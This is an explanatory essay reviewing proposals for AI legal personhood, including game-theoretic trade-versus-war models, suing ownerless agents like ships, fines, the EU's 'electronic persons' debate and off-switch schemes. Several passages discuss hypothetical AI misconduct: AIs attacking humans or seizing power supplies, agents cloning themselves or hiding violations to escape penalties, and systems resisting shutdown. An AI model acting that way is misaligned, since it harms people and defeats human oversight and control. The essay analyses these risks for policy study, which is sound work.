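Both sides must expect trade to last. Salib and Goldstein do not discount future gains, and suggest that doing so would generally just increase the number of trades needed, which is too optimistic. Suppose each trade had a 0.1% chance of being the last. There would be 1,000 trades on average, worth a total of 3,000 to each side, so attacking would again be the better choice. Trade is the better choice only if that chance is below 0.06%. With one trade a day, this allows roughly a 20% chance each year that trade will end, but with one a month, less than 1%.

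A known end date would be worse, because an AI that knew when it would stop needing people could gain 5,000 by attacking at the last trade and only 3 by completing it. Humans who foresaw this would attack earlier, the AI would anticipate that, and cooperation could break down from the start. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their result requires a game with no fixed end.

The AIs' goals must also be stable and long-term. A developer that retrains a model every few months may change the goal the model was saving computing time for. An agent that aims only to finish today's task gains nothing from being able to trade next year.

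Humans must still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think they might, even if AIs became better at everything, and give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in earnings, so she pays a slower accountant $300. An AI short of computer chips might similarly pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its chips for more valuable work. But if it were short of electricity, which people also need, it might do better to seize the power supply and let humans "starve in the dark".

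The balance of power matters too. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. War would be worth 40% to each side, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave them more. If the AIs' chance of winning rose to 90%, war would be worth 72% to them and 8% to humans. Both sides could still prefer peace, but the AIs would want more than 72% of everything, leaving humans with less than 28%. The model is about avoiding war, and the resulting peace could still be very bad for people.

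Finally, humans must be able to keep their promises. Salib and Goldstein think it would be safer to grant rights too early than too late, partly because people would probably withdraw them after a frightening attack. But an AI has a reason to save and trade only if it expects to keep its earnings, and a peaceful system might fear losing everything if another system attacked. The model leaves out this problem because it treats all AIs as one player, which may be reasonable for identical copies but not for rival systems from several developers.

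*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) uses a different game, in which humans choose between trusting an AI and moving against it first. Trust is stable only if the AI would lose by confrontation. In Salib and Goldstein's first table, AIs gain 2,000 by attacking peaceful humans, and trade is meant to turn that gain into a loss. In both models, the outcome depends on whether the AI would gain or lose by confrontation, but neither provides a way to measure this in a real system.

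### Suing an agent like a ship

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, focus more on accountability than on war in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025). They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can divide up as it finds useful. For example, a society could make an AI system subject to penalties without giving it a vote, and without first deciding whether it is conscious.

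Their main example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm. Ships pose a similar problem because they can do enormous damage while their owners are abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Maritime law therefore lets a claimant sue the ship itself. A court can have the ship seized and, if the owner does not come forward, sell it or its cargo to pay the claim. By analogy, a court could seize an agent's money or order somebody to stop its software.

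Many supporters of human control propose requiring every AI system to have a human or corporate sponsor. Leibo and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because a sponsor might argue that the harm was unforeseeable or might be impossible to find. They would require certain systems to register as legal persons, and a court could cancel the registration.

The fact that claimants can sue a ship is a good argument for letting courts act against an agent's assets when its owner is missing, but a weaker one for giving the agent rights. The ship still cannot own its cargo or sue the harbour. American prosecutors bring similar cases against property. In 2020 they sued about 69,370 bitcoin linked to Silk Road, an online drug market, and the bitcoin did not have to be a legal person.

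A ship is also much easier to hold than an AI agent, because it is one valuable object and cannot copy itself. Leibo and colleagues concede that an agent might clone itself and get new credentials to escape a penalty, much as the owners of a "phoenix company" abandon its debts and start again under another name. If the trading company's agent had been ownerless, a court might have seized the $30,000, but selling the software would have raised almost nothing, because anyone could download the same model.

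### Would an agent respond to a fine?

The commentary in AI Frontiers argues, much like the case for algorithmic corporations, that an agent needing resources to pursue its goals has a reason to avoid losing them. It adds that a judge could bar a lawbreaking agent from buying computing power, and that companies respond to fines even though they aren't conscious.

AI Frontiers concedes that fines on companies work through people who fear prison, lawsuits or angry shareholders, which weakens the comparison. How companies behave is therefore poor evidence of how software with no such people behind it would behave. The agents in use in 2026 are not very reassuring. Luna had a budget and a profit target but lost track of the attendance policy it had written, and a similar agent might also lose track of a fine.

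An agent that had been fined might also go on breaking rules wherever detection was unlikely, like the machine corporation that profits from fraud despite the expected fine.

Researchers could test much of this without changing the law. They could give many copies of an agent their own budgets, deduct fines for breaking rules, and vary the chance of detection to see whether the copies broke fewer rules or just hid their violations better. AI Frontiers favours similar small trials. It also says today's language models probably should not receive legal personhood.

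### Europe's "electronic persons"

The European Parliament considered a version of this idea in February 2017, when it asked the European Commission to study a special legal status for the most sophisticated robots, which might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. In *From Slaves to Synths*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman groups this request with Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to a robot called Sophia that year, and describes such gestures as publicity stunts. This is a little harsh on the Parliament, which had listed the status as one of several options, including compulsory insurance, for compensating victims.

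The EU did not adopt the proposal. In 2018 more than 150 specialists in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against it. The following year, an expert group advising the Commission concluded that autonomous systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they caused could generally be attributed to existing persons. In October 2020 the Parliament itself stated that AI systems had neither legal personality nor human conscience. The EU instead proposed two directives on the liability of companies that make and use AI, adopting one and later withdrawing the other.

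### Shields, power and parrots

Chesterman's main objection is that personhood would protect the companies that make AI. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for an accident. Making the car liable would be an "empty formality" if it owned nothing. If it had a fund of $50,000 and caused injuries costing $800,000, a victim who could claim only against the car would be $750,000 short.

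A legislature could avoid this by making the car liable in addition to the manufacturer. The victim could then recover the full $800,000, but a solvent manufacturer could have paid that anyway. Personhood would help the victim mainly when the manufacturer was bankrupt or impossible to find, and compulsory insurance would cover many of those cases without giving the car any rights.

Another objection is that owning property could make an AI system powerful enough to stop needing people. Salib and Goldstein accept that this could happen, and that rights might then only delay a conflict until humans were certain to lose it. They would therefore deny AIs any right to copy themselves, improve their own abilities or keep their activities private. They would also prohibit AIs from buying weapons or political influence, and base penalties on how much a breach helped an AI escape control, even if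 the breach had not yet caused harm.

Those restrictions would be essential, but they bring back the problem of control, because officials would have to detect secret copies and hidden purchases by systems that might be better at hiding them than officials are at finding them. Salib and Goldstein reply that a dangerous system could gain power without rights, by persuading people to help it or by spreading online. That is true, but rights would also protect the system's savings, so a government that wanted to freeze them on suspicion might first have to convince a judge.

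Chesterman also rejects the idea that an AI system deserves legal status because it talks like a person. Convincing conversation shows skill at imitation, which is not grounds for legal status. This is a good answer to some campaigns. Brakel describes users who said OpenAI violated an older model's rights by retiring it, and a funeral for a Claude model that more than a hundred people attended. Chesterman's objection does not answer the arguments about trade or ownerless agents, which would apply equally to a system that never spoke. Chesterman thinks the law could recognise AI systems as persons but should not do so now, and would reconsider if one ever demonstrated consciousness, empathy and accountability.

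### Keeping an off-switch

Several prominent opponents of AI rights, including Harari and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, worry that rights would make it harder to switch off a dangerous system. Heather Alexander and Jonathan Simon reply in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that the law already allows for switching one off, because the state could dissolve an AI system that was only a corporate person. They see a conflict only if the law recognised some future system as a natural person, with fundamental rights that no state could revoke.

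Even then, they distinguish switching a system off from deleting it. If its operator preserved its weights and current state, the system could later resume where it had stopped. The pause would restrict its liberty, as quarantine restricts a patient's, but would not end its existence. It would also harm the system less than detention harms a person, who ages and loses part of their life while detained. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

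Under their scheme, a separate monitoring system could immediately suspend a dangerous AI. A board of humans and AI persons would then review the case, and a representative would speak for the suspended system. The government would have to regularly justify keeping it suspended. Alexander and Simon think this could make shutdown easier, because a system that expects to resume later has less reason to resist. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) also suggests that a stable legal status could encourage advanced systems to cooperate.

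The proposal convincingly answers the claim that rights would make an off-switch illegal, but it does less to show that the switch would work. Pausing one copy of a system does not pause the copies on other servers. The promise of a restart also has to be believable. Alexander and Simon concede that a permanent suspension would amount to deletion, so a government that never restarted anything would give later systems a strong reason to resist. They do not propose these rights for current systems, and they regard the scheme as a fallback in case a ban on building such AI fails.

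In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) proposes a compromise based on company law. An AI system would run a limited-purpose operating company, owned by a human-controlled holding company that would bear ultimate liability. This would protect creditors better than Delaware's liability shield, as long as the holding company had money. But if the people controlling the holding company could withdraw the operating company's earnings at any time, the AI would have little to lose, and the incentive in Salib and Goldstein's model would largely disappear.

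*Against Coercion* (2026) goes to the opposite extreme. It proposes giving an AI system inalienable ownership of its weights and of the computing power it needs to exist, on the theory that a secure system would find a violent takeover inefficient. Such a system would have less to fear from people, but a court could not punish it by seizing its most valuable assets. More secure property gives an AI more to gain from peace but leaves people with less control over it, and none of these designs avoids that trade-off.

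### Facts and values

Much of the disagreement is about facts. Nobody yet knows whether advanced agents will have stable goals, respond honestly to fines or need human labour for long. Experiments can help answer the first two questions, and the prices that AI-run businesses pay for human work might provide early evidence on the third. Scholars also disagree about whether people would take rights back. Salib and Goldstein expect them to do so if AIs prove dangerous, whereas Chesterman observes that legal systems have rarely withdrawn personhood after granting it.

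People would still disagree about other questions even with perfect evidence. Even if everyone agreed that rights would cut the chance of a catastrophic conflict from 10% to 5%, but would also leave AIs owning half the world's wealth within fifty years, some people would accept that trade and others would think it gave up too much of humanity's future. Brakel cites a June 2026 poll of registered American voters, which is evidence of what they want but not of what would make them safer. In that poll, 77% said AI should always be a tool under human control, and only 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights.

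Moral status is also partly a question of value. If an AI system could suffer, people might owe it some protection even if that made them slightly less safe. Brensing separates what humans owe an AI system from what legal powers it should have. The law already makes this distinction, since it protects animals without letting them own property and lets companies own property even though they cannot suffer.

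When to give AI systems rights is a question of both facts and values. A law that reserved certain acts for humans for ten years would be compatible with the views of AI Frontiers and of Alexander and Simon, since neither seeks rights for current systems. Ten years might be too long for Salib and Goldstein, who want rights in place by the time the first AI system could seriously threaten people and doubt that anyone will know that date in advance.
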